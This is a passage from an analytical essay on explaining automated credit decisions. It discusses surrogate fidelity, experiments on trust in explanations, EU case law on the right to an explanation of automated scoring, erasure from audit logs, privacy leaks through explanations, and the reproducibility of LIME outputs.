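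Rudin argues that imperfect explanations mislead, since a surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. If people cannot know whether a given explanation is correct, they cannot know whether to trust it or the model. An applicant is in this position, but the bank can run both models on every applicant and withhold the tree's reasons wherever the two disagree. That check would still miss cases where the tree matches the model's answer for the wrong reason, as the guarantor tree did.

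Some philosophers of science reply that a false explanation can still be a good one. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, observes that science has not historically demanded strict truth, and that scientists often use idealisations, which are deliberate distortions. The ideal gas law, for instance, treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. This is false of every real gas, but the law works well at low pressure, and engineers know roughly where it stops working. *Idealization and Explainable AI* treats surrogates as idealisations, and counts them as successful if they help the people concerned understand why a system made a particular decision.

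*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) sets the condition that people must be aware of where and how an explanation departs from the truth. Engineers who use the gas law meet that condition. An applicant who receives the two-question tree does not, because she doesn't know that it misses 45 of every 100 refusals, or whether hers is one of them. Sullivan's defence also has limits, since that paper aims to distinguish idealisations from deceptive "explanations".

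*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* also argues that readable models are themselves simplifications, so that surrogates are no worse in kind. This reply runs together two things that a model can simplify. A readable scorecard simplifies the behaviour of borrowers, but it is the exact rule by which the bank decides. A surrogate simplifies that rule as well. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, keep the two apart by writing

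f ← h* ← g*,

where f is the real phenomenon, h* the model that approximates it, and g* the explanation that approximates the model. Oh and Jin argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model would not show that the model works the way the world does. A faithful explanation can reveal that debts lower the score without showing that debts cause people to default. The same is true of a readable scorecard, so Rudin's preferred models have no advantage here.

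On this view, explanations can still suggest hypotheses, which scientists then check against theory or new experiments. But an applicant who is refused credit wants to know what the bank did, and the commentary on Regulation B requires the lender to disclose "the actual reasons". The appeal to idealisation is therefore a fair defence of post-hoc explanations in research, but a weak one for refusal letters.

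### What a readable model would cost

Even if surrogates mislead applicants, banks should switch to readable models only if those models predict well enough. A less accurate model also does harm, because the bank refuses more people who would have repaid or lends more to people who will struggle. Rudin's experience suggests that switching often loses no accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Because the team could interpret the results, they were able to find errors in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models they found were small and readable.

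That is one team's experience, which Rudin published in 2018. Selbæk and Hammer's more recent study supports it, since their readable model scored only 0.017 below the black boxes on average across datasets. But the gap can be much larger on a particular task, so the bank would have to measure it on its own 80,000 loans.

Simple models also leave less room for clerical errors, and these errors can offset some of a complex model's advantage. Rudin calculates that if staff mistype 1% of the facts that COMPAS needs, over half of all defendants will have at least one mistake in their file. By the same reasoning, the chance of at least one error among the loan model's forty inputs is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. With four inputs, it would be about 4%. Measuring accuracy on clean test data does not reveal this difference.

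Rudin suggests two rules. The stricter one would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. Rudin concedes that applying it too broadly could discourage companies from working in areas where machine learning might benefit society. The milder rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The bank would then have to make a serious attempt at a readable model and publish the difference in accuracy. This takes effort, since readable models are harder to compute and, as Rudin admits, many organisations have nobody trained to build them. Without such a rule, the bank has little reason to check whether a readable model could replace its 600 trees.

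A readable model helps the people it scores only if it is also public. According to Rudin, the documentation of COMPAS indicates that the model would be interpretable if its owner did not keep it secret.

For a lender with forty meaningful columns of data, Rudin's conclusion seems right unless the lender can show a real loss of accuracy. The main reasons to accept the conclusion are that this loss is small and that applicants need true reasons. The claim that imperfect explanations mislead is too sweeping to be a main reason. The conclusion is harder to apply to images, where Rudin acknowledges that deep learning is much more accurate, though some kinds of interpretability are possible there too.

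### An experiment on accuracy, fidelity and trust

Experiments can partly answer whether explanations mislead people. For *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) recruited 327 people online, of whom 286 gave usable answers. Each person labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled the same tweets again with a classifier's output on the screen.

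Papenmeier and colleagues used three classifiers, which were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. The least accurate one had learned from reversed labels. Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw four highlighted words in each tweet, which were either the words that mattered most to the classifier or words picked at random. To check fidelity, the researchers deleted everything except the highlighted words and ran the classifiers again. At least 97% of the outputs stayed the same when the remaining words were the ones that mattered most, compared with 72% to 77% when they were random.

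This gave nine groups. In each cell below, the first number is the average score on a trust questionnaire. The second is the share of opportunities in which people switched from a correct label to the classifier's wrong one.

| Classifier's accuracy | Words that mattered | Random words | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7; 36% | 2.7; 17% | 3.0; 6% |
| 76% | 2.6; 12% | 2.2; 13% | 2.6; 11% |
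| 3% | 1.9; 7% | 2.0; 7% | 2.0; 9% |

The classifier's accuracy affected stated trust more than the explanations did, and none of the explanations increased it. Random highlights lowered trust in the classifier that was 76% accurate. They also made people more willing to correct it. People switched from its wrong label to the right one in 19% of opportunities, compared with 5% when they saw no explanation.

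The top row is more worrying because people followed the best classifier's mistakes least when it came without an explanation, even though that was when they trusted it most. Faithful highlights raised the rate at which people followed its mistakes from 6% to 36%, more than random highlights did. An explanation that correctly shows why a classifier made a mistake can also make the mistake more persuasive.

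This result is based on very few decisions. The best classifier made so few errors that each person had about one chance to follow a wrong prediction. With about 32 people in a group, 36% and 6% correspond to roughly 11 people and 2. Papenmeier and colleagues describe the behavioural results as ambiguous and highly variable. Their unfaithful explanations were also obviously implausible, unlike the bank's simple tree. The study therefore leaves open whether people would accept an explanation that looks sensible but is false, although the law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's study readily accepted such explanations.

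### Whether explanations make people follow wrong outputs

Larger experiments have since given mixed results. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues reported five experiments in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI system. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers in some conditions, mainly when they made an answer much easier to check.

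*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) helps explain the difference. It reanalyses two controlled studies by estimating how much useful information an explanation adds to what people can work out unaided. In one study, people had to spot fake hotel reviews, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether reviews were positive or negative. Most people can do that without help, and the explanations added almost nothing. The reanalysis measures the quality of decisions in general, so it is only indirect evidence about reliance on wrong outputs.

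These studies suggest that an explanation protects people when it gives them something they can check and did not already know. Otherwise it may only make the output more convincing. In the woman's case, "Length of employment: 0 years (field blank)" points the loan officer to the error, while "Debts above 40% of income" gives the officer little to check. *Explanations are a Means to an End* recommends testing people without explanations first. The bank could have its officers review old cases this way, see which of the model's mistakes they miss, and then choose explanations that supply the missing information.

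### Choosing between surrogates

Several surrogates can have similar fidelity but explain the model's decisions differently, so a bank could pick the one that makes its model look best. Publishing the fidelity figure would not reveal the selection, because the rejected surrogates may have had the same figure.

It would help more if the bank disclosed how it chose the tree. The analysts could file a dated selection rule before fitting anything, such as "the smallest tree that reproduces at least 75% of refusals". They could also report every surrogate they fitted and the inputs each one used. If seven of eight trees with about 93% agreement included length of employment and the bank published the eighth, an auditor would want to know why. Listing all the model's inputs next to the published tree would show readers what the tree leaves out. Separate fidelity figures for refusals and for different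 groups of applicants would show where the tree fits badly.

All of this depends on the bank reporting honestly. Analysts could try twenty trees in private and then write a rule that selects their favourite. An independent auditor with permission to query the loan model could fit a new surrogate without relying on the bank's account, and could change one input at a time to test whether the published reasons reflect how the model scores applicants. The applicant needs only one sentence about this in her letter, stating whether the reasons given came from the model that scored her or from a surrogate.

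## When full records conflict with privacy, secrecy and clarity

To remove every doubt about a refusal letter, a bank could attach its full records: the model's 600 trees, the 80,000 past loans, the code and the logs. But the applicant could not read it all, past borrowers would lose their privacy, and competitors would get the model for free. European courts have ruled on how much of such a record a person can demand, and data protection law limits how long the bank may keep it.

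### A phone contract in Vienna

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in court papers as CK. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically and found her creditworthiness insufficient. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score suggesting that her credit standing was very good. It refused to disclose anything more, citing trade secrets.

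An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not told CK enough, but the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. She went to a second court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her. The expert said this included her data, the mathematical formula and the value the agency had given her on each factor. The expert also wanted the agency to give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

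The second court referred the matter to the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a person in CK's position can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must still provide an explanation even if its system is complex.

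The explanation must let the person understand which of her data the company used. The CJEU's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must understand how the company used them, but the summary is not binding. The judgment suggests that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. A printout of the loan model's 600 trees would therefore not meet the requirement. Telling her "with six years of employment, your score would have been 601" would probably meet much of it.

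The words "actually applied" come close to requiring faithful explanations, which Article 86 of the AI Act does not do as directly. A short decision tree that attributes the decision to the wrong input does not describe the procedure actually applied, even if it is easy to read. The Court also held that if the profile used to refuse CK differed from the one the agency had sent her, the agency had to explain the difference.

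### How the Court weighs trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU rejected that rule because the GDPR requires the competing interests to be weighed in each case. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The applicant may be allowed to see all of it, part of it or, presumably, none.

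A company can therefore no longer decide alone that its secret outweighs the applicant's right. But the applicant, though entitled to a true explanation, may not get the material needed to check it. CK could have used the expert's list of other people's scores to test the agency's account herself, but under the judgment a court may have to do that for her.

The formula does not give CK an explanation, but without it an expert could hardly check whether the agency told her the truth.

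### What later courts have made of the judgment

The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Credit agencies often reply that they only calculate scores and that somebody else decides. Most of the later cases are about this point, so they concern who gets an explanation more than what it must contain.

The German regional court LG Bayreuth held in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) that a score can itself be the decision if a third party's choice depends substantially on it. If the third party pays for the scores, the court presumes that the third party relied on them, but the scoring agency can try to prove otherwise. An Austrian court took a similar view of third-party reliance, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*.

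The appeal court in Stuttgart disagreed. According to Reed Smith's *IT Data Protection Update Germany* (2026), it held that calculating a score is profiling but not a decision, and it refused to order disclosure of the weights. It cited the CJEU's judgment in support and expressly departed from two rulings by the appeal court in Dresden.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice took up the Dresden cases, which concern the country's best-known credit agency, SCHUFA, in October 2026. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, describes one claimant who had received a table of every score sent out in the previous twelve months, with risk ratings for different types of data. For enquiries from a single bank, the stated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%. Although SCHUFA had disclosed many numbers, nothing in the letter explained why they varied, and the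 claimant could not tell.

The federal court partly set aside the judgments in four cases and sent them back to Dresden, as Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, and ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) report. The lower court must examine whether a company's decision depended substantially on the score. Commentators disagree about whom this helps. Pfitzer considers it a considerable help to claimants, because they can cite the short time between the score's transmission and the refusal as evidence. Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, calls it a win for the data collectors. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, warns against dismissing the rulings as outdated merely because SCHUFA is already replacing its old model.

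Austria's highest administrative court, the VwGH (2026), also confirmed that a person needs an actual automated decision against them to be entitled to an explanation of the logic, and that the possibility of harm is not enough. Someone who is curious about their score but has not been refused anything may therefore get no explanation. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, a German court found no confidentiality interest that outweighed the claimant's rights, given that SCHUFA had already promised full transparency for future scores.

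These rulings make ordinary records valuable to applicants. The bank's log shows the model's score at 09:14 and the loan officer's confirmation at 09:40. If the officer handled thirty other cases in those 26 minutes, the woman has a good argument that the score decided her case. Without these times, she would have to find other evidence.

### Erasing an entry from a tamper-evident log

The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased, for instance when the organisation no longer needs it. But the bank may keep data that another law requires it to keep or that it needs for legal claims. The woman probably cannot force the bank to delete the record of her refusal while she can still sue over it, so the right to erasure conflicts with logging mainly once the bank no longer has either reason to keep the record.

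By then the bank may have sealed her entry into a log designed to reveal any deletion. The check on Nakrani's audit trail, for example, reports any deletion as tampering, so it cannot distinguish a lawful erasure from a cover-up.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, addressed the problem for blockchains in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The EDPB published a draft in April 2025 and adopted the final text in July 2026. The guidelines generally advise organisations not to store personal data on a blockchain. An organisation cannot plead that deletion is technically impossible, because it chose the technology. If it did not plan for erasure from the start, it may have to delete the whole chain.

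In its consultation report, the EDPB (2026) mentions complaints that the guidelines "ban public blockchains" and treats them as general opinions unrelated to the substance. The complaints are exaggerated, though the guidelines do tell organisations to use a public chain only if one of their purposes requires public access. Part of the guidance does not apply to a chain that a single organisation runs for itself, as the bank might, but the bank must still assess whether it needs one.

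The woman has a right to have "0 years of employment" corrected to six, but the log entry accurately records what the model received and is her best evidence that the bank made a mistake. The bank should correct her customer file and add a new log entry that refers to the old one. The EDPB accepts this method in some cases, although the original entry remains visible.

### Why a hashed customer number can still be personal data

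Replacing names or customer numbers with hashes does not by itself make a log anonymous, though developers often assume it does. Suppose the bank's customer numbers have eight digits, so there are 100 million of them. With so few possible inputs, anybody can hash every number and look for a match, even if the hash function is impossible to reverse. An ordinary graphics card can compute a billion hashes per second, so this takes a tenth of a second.

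The bank can defend against guessing by mixing a long secret key into each hash. A key of 256 random bits has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to try. The EDPB still considers the keyed hash personal data, because anyone who holds both the key and the customer list, as the bank does, can connect the hash to a person.

A constant hash also links a customer's entries. If the same string appears beside a refusal in March, a missed payment in June and another refusal in September, a reader learns that customer's history without knowing their name. One outside fact, such as the date of one refusal, may then be enough to identify the customer.

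How far this reaches is subject to some legal dispute. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the CJEU held that data with the names replaced is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who cannot realistically identify anyone. That could help an outside researcher who receives only the bank's hashes, but it would not help the bank itself.

The traceability system FG-Trac hashes each person's identifier without a key. The EDPB warns that unkeyed hashes generally give too little protection on a public chain. This warning applies only indirectly to FG-Trac, because Chen and colleagues keep the hashes in off-chain logs that only authorised users can query. Adding a key would still be an easy improvement.

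### What each remedy leaves behind

The proposed remedies all separate the proof that a record existed from the record itself, so the bank can destroy the record and keep the proof. They differ in what remains after the record is destroyed.

| Remedy | What the bank deletes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the data outside the ledger, with a keyed hash inside | The data and the key | A hash that nobody should be able to link to her, unless the key leaked or the algorithm is broken |
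| Encrypt the data inside the ledger | The key | The full record in encrypted form |
| Store a cryptographic commitment | The data and the random number used to make the commitment | A string that fits every possible record equally well |
| Set a retention limit and start a new log each month | The whole expired log | The published root, and entries about her in newer logs |

Encryption with key deletion is the weakest of these over long periods. The EDPB notes that encrypted personal data are still personal data and that even excellent encryption will eventually fail if the chain lasts indefinitely. It tells organisations to consider quantum computers when they assess this risk. If a forgotten copy of the key remains in a backup, the data can still be decrypted right away.

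A commitment lets the bank fix a value without revealing it and prove later what the value was. In a perfectly hiding scheme, every possible score has some random number that would have produced the same commitment, so once the bank deletes the real score and its random number, even unlimited computing power cannot recover the score from the commitment. This is the cleanest remedy in theory, but it depends on the bank deleting every copy outside the ledger.

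Starting a new log each month lets the bank delete an old one without breaking the checks on the rest. But it doesn't help somebody who has a right to erasure before the log is due for deletion. It is also hard to decide how long to keep each log. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but CK was still in court more than five years after winning in 2019. A bank that deletes logs as soon as the law allows may protect its applicants' privacy but also destroy their evidence.

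Successfully erasing records always limits what can be reproduced later. If the bank deletes the woman's forty inputs, nobody can rerun her score. If it deletes fifty past borrowers from the file of 80,000 loans, nobody can rebuild model 7 exactly, and the auditor has to accept a close match. The saved model still reflects those fifty borrowers, because deleting their records does not undo the training.

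### What explanations reveal about training data

Explanations can also expose people's private information. An explanation that shows past borrowers who resemble the applicant discloses their records directly. A detailed decision tree can reveal nearly as much. If one leaf covers borrowers over 70 with three mortgages, and the bank has had only one such customer, a neighbour may be able to infer from the label "refuse" how that loan ended.

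Less obvious leaks come from membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. A successful attack on the bank's model would reveal that the person once had a loan there, and one on a model trained only on patients with a certain disease would reveal the person's diagnosis.

*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2021) tests whether attackers can use a model's explanations to identify its training data. A model is often more confident about examples it was trained on, so they tend to lie further from the boundary between two outputs. Small changes to these examples have little effect on the output, and explanations computed from the model's gradients have a different pattern from those for new examples. An attacker can look for that pattern to tell whether an example was in the training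 data. Gradient-based explanations leaked a significant amount of information on several datasets, while methods that perturb the input, such as LIME, resisted these attacks better.

That resistance was partly due to the attacks available at the time. In *Please Tell Me More* (2024), Liu, Wu and colleagues altered the inputs that the explanation ranked highest and measured how fast the model's confidence fell. They found leakage with seven explanation methods, even when the attacker did not know the training data or the design of the model, and existing defences did little against the attack. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (2023), Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel showed that counterfactuals leak too, because the distance from a person to the nearest accepted case can help reveal whether that person was in the training data. This is awkward for the law, since the CJEU suggested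 this kind of explanation.

Several factors limit the risk to any one applicant. These attacks work best on models that have partly memorised their training data, and an attacker normally needs to have the target's full record already. A letter with two reasons also reveals much less than a table of forty attributions.

### What explanations reveal about the model

Companies also worry that explanations will help competitors copy their models. Suppose a lender's score were linear, with forty weights and a constant. Somebody who sees only scores would need 41 suitable applications to solve for the 41 numbers. A gradient explanation lists all forty weights, so one explanation and one score are enough to reconstruct the whole model. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) proved in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* that gradients also greatly reduce the number of queries needed to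 reconstruct simple neural networks.

The loan model is harder to copy because its score moves in steps. But each letter that says "with debts below 38%, we would have accepted you" gives one exact point on the boundary between acceptance and refusal. A website that collected ten thousand letters could map a good part of that boundary, even though each letter alone revealed almost nothing. Some of this disclosure is desirable, since applicants who know the rule can meet it. The bank has a better case for secrecy about inputs that people can fake, such as the stated purpose of the loan.

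### What privacy costs in fidelity

Differential privacy is the standard way to limit such leaks. A method M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person and any set of outputs S,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S).

A small ε means nobody can learn much about whether a given person was in the data. With ε = 0.1, including one person's data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. Developers usually achieve this by adding random noise.

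The cost in fidelity can be worked out for the bank's surrogate tree. The analysts label each leaf by majority: if the model refused most of the applicants who reached it, the label is "refuse". To protect those applicants, they add noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε to the difference between refusals and acceptances. If one side leads by d applicants, the noise reverses the label with probability

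½ e^(−εd).

The model refused 200 of the 300 applicants in one leaf and 8 of the 12 in another. Without noise, both leaves agree with the model on 67% of their applicants.

| Leaf | Lead | Chance of a reversed label, ε = 1 | Chance of a reversed label, ε = 0.1 | Average fidelity, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 applicants | 100 | Practically 0 | 0.002% | 66.7% |
| 12 applicants | 4 | 0.9% | 34% | 55.5% |

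The noise added for privacy lowers fidelity by 11 points for the small group here and leaves it unchanged for the large one. Applicants with unusual circumstances need the noise most because they are the easiest to identify, but it also gives them the worst explanations. The small group's loss would barely change an overall fidelity figure. The calculation is also optimistic, because the tree's questions come from the same applicants' data and would need noise too, and because the guarantee does not cover the people whose loans trained the model.

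The bank could instead add the noise while training the loan model. Anything computed from that model alone would then have the same privacy protection, so the analysts could explain the model faithfully without weakening it. But the noise would make the model's predictions less accurate, so some applicants would get wrong decisions even though the explanations accurately described how the model reached them.

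Repeated explanations weaken privacy further if each one draws on the same people's data. In the simplest accounting, the values of ε add up, so a thousand letters at 0.1 each come to 100, which guarantees practically nothing. Patel, Shokri and Zick (2022), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, reduce this privacy loss by reusing earlier private explanations for later queries. A single published tree has an advantage here because the bank incurs the loss only once.

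### A LIME explanation that changes on the second run

Privacy is a reason to keep fewer records, but an explanation that nobody can reproduce is hard to defend in court. Suppose the bank used LIME for the woman's letter and gave short employment as the main reason. A year later the auditor runs LIME again and finds that debts are the main reason. The bank may have invented its reason, or the difference may have an innocent cause.

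LIME creates its variants at random, so a different random seed gives different variants and slightly different coefficients. It also needs background data. By default, the usual software splits each numerical input at the quartiles of that data, so "short employment" may mean under 18 months with one background file and under two years with another. The model may also have changed. With full records, the auditor can restore the original seed, background data and model, then vary one at a time.

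| Run | Model | Background data | Seed | Employment | Debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's letter | 7 | March | 311 | −31 | −28 |
| Auditor's first rerun | 7 | March | 902 | −27 | −30 |
| Recorded seed restored | 7 | March | 311 | −31 | −28 |
| Current background data | 7 | Today's | 311 | −24 | −29 |
| Current model | 8 | March | 311 | −12 | −33 |

The third row shows that the bank did not invent the reason. Without the seed, the auditor would have had only the first two rows and could not have told an unlucky draw from a lie. The software version and the settings, including the number of variants and the width of the neighbourhood, matter too.

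An exact match doesn't make the explanation good. Suppose LIME would give coefficients of −30 for employment and −28 for debts with unlimited variants, but with 500 variants each coefficient has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3. The difference between the coefficients then has a standard deviation of 3√2, or about 4.2, so roughly 32% of runs reverse their order. With 25,000 variants, the errors shrink by a factor of √50, and about one run in 2,300 reverses the order. The bank should have used more variants or told the woman that both reasons mattered about equally.

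Recording the seed also does not stop a bank from trying fifty seeds and keeping the explanation it likes best. The bank could instead derive the seed from the application number, using a rule it fixes in advance. The auditor should run other seeds either way.

The conflict with privacy depends partly on the explanation method. LIME needs only summary figures from the background data, such as means and quartiles, so the bank can keep those and delete the borrowers' rows. SHAP usually compares an applicant with actual rows, so to reproduce its results later the bank must keep either real people's data or a set of artificial records made in advance. This is a fair reason to prefer LIME when both methods explain the model equally well.

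Explanations also help people check records, since a letter that gives length of employment as the reason can reveal the "0 years" in the bank's log.

### Access by role

Since no single document suits everyone, the bank can give different people different parts of the record.

| Person | Needs | Can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Her forty stored values, the facts that decided the case, a change that would have reversed it, and a receipt for the log entry | The formula and other people's data |
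| Loan officer | The score's meaning, blank or unusual inputs, and the kinds of case the model gets wrong | The training data |
| Auditor | Permission to query model 7, the logs, and the settings and seed behind each explanation | Borrowers' names, in most cases |
| Court or data protection authority | Whatever the parties dispute, including alleged trade secrets | Records unrelated to the dispute |

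European trade secret law already allows a version of this in lawsuits over stolen secrets. A judge can limit access to documents and hearings to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. A court in a case like CK's could do the same, letting her lawyer examine the formula under a duty of confidentiality.

Layers of access help with secrecy and clarity, but the applicant still has to trust people she cannot check. CK had reason to be suspicious because the agency sent her a very good score after the operator had refused her for a bad one. If the agency had sent a mediocre score and a plausible reason, she would probably have accepted both, and no court would have looked at the formula. Random audits of letters that nobody has complained about would catch some of these cases.

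The bank also initially decides what goes into each layer, and the layers can contradict one another. An auditor should therefore compare the letter with the logged explanation, and the logged explanation with the model. If the bank has deleted the inputs or never logged the seed, a judge with full access cannot recover them. A judge who receives everything still has to understand 600 trees and will need an expert, as the court in Vienna did.
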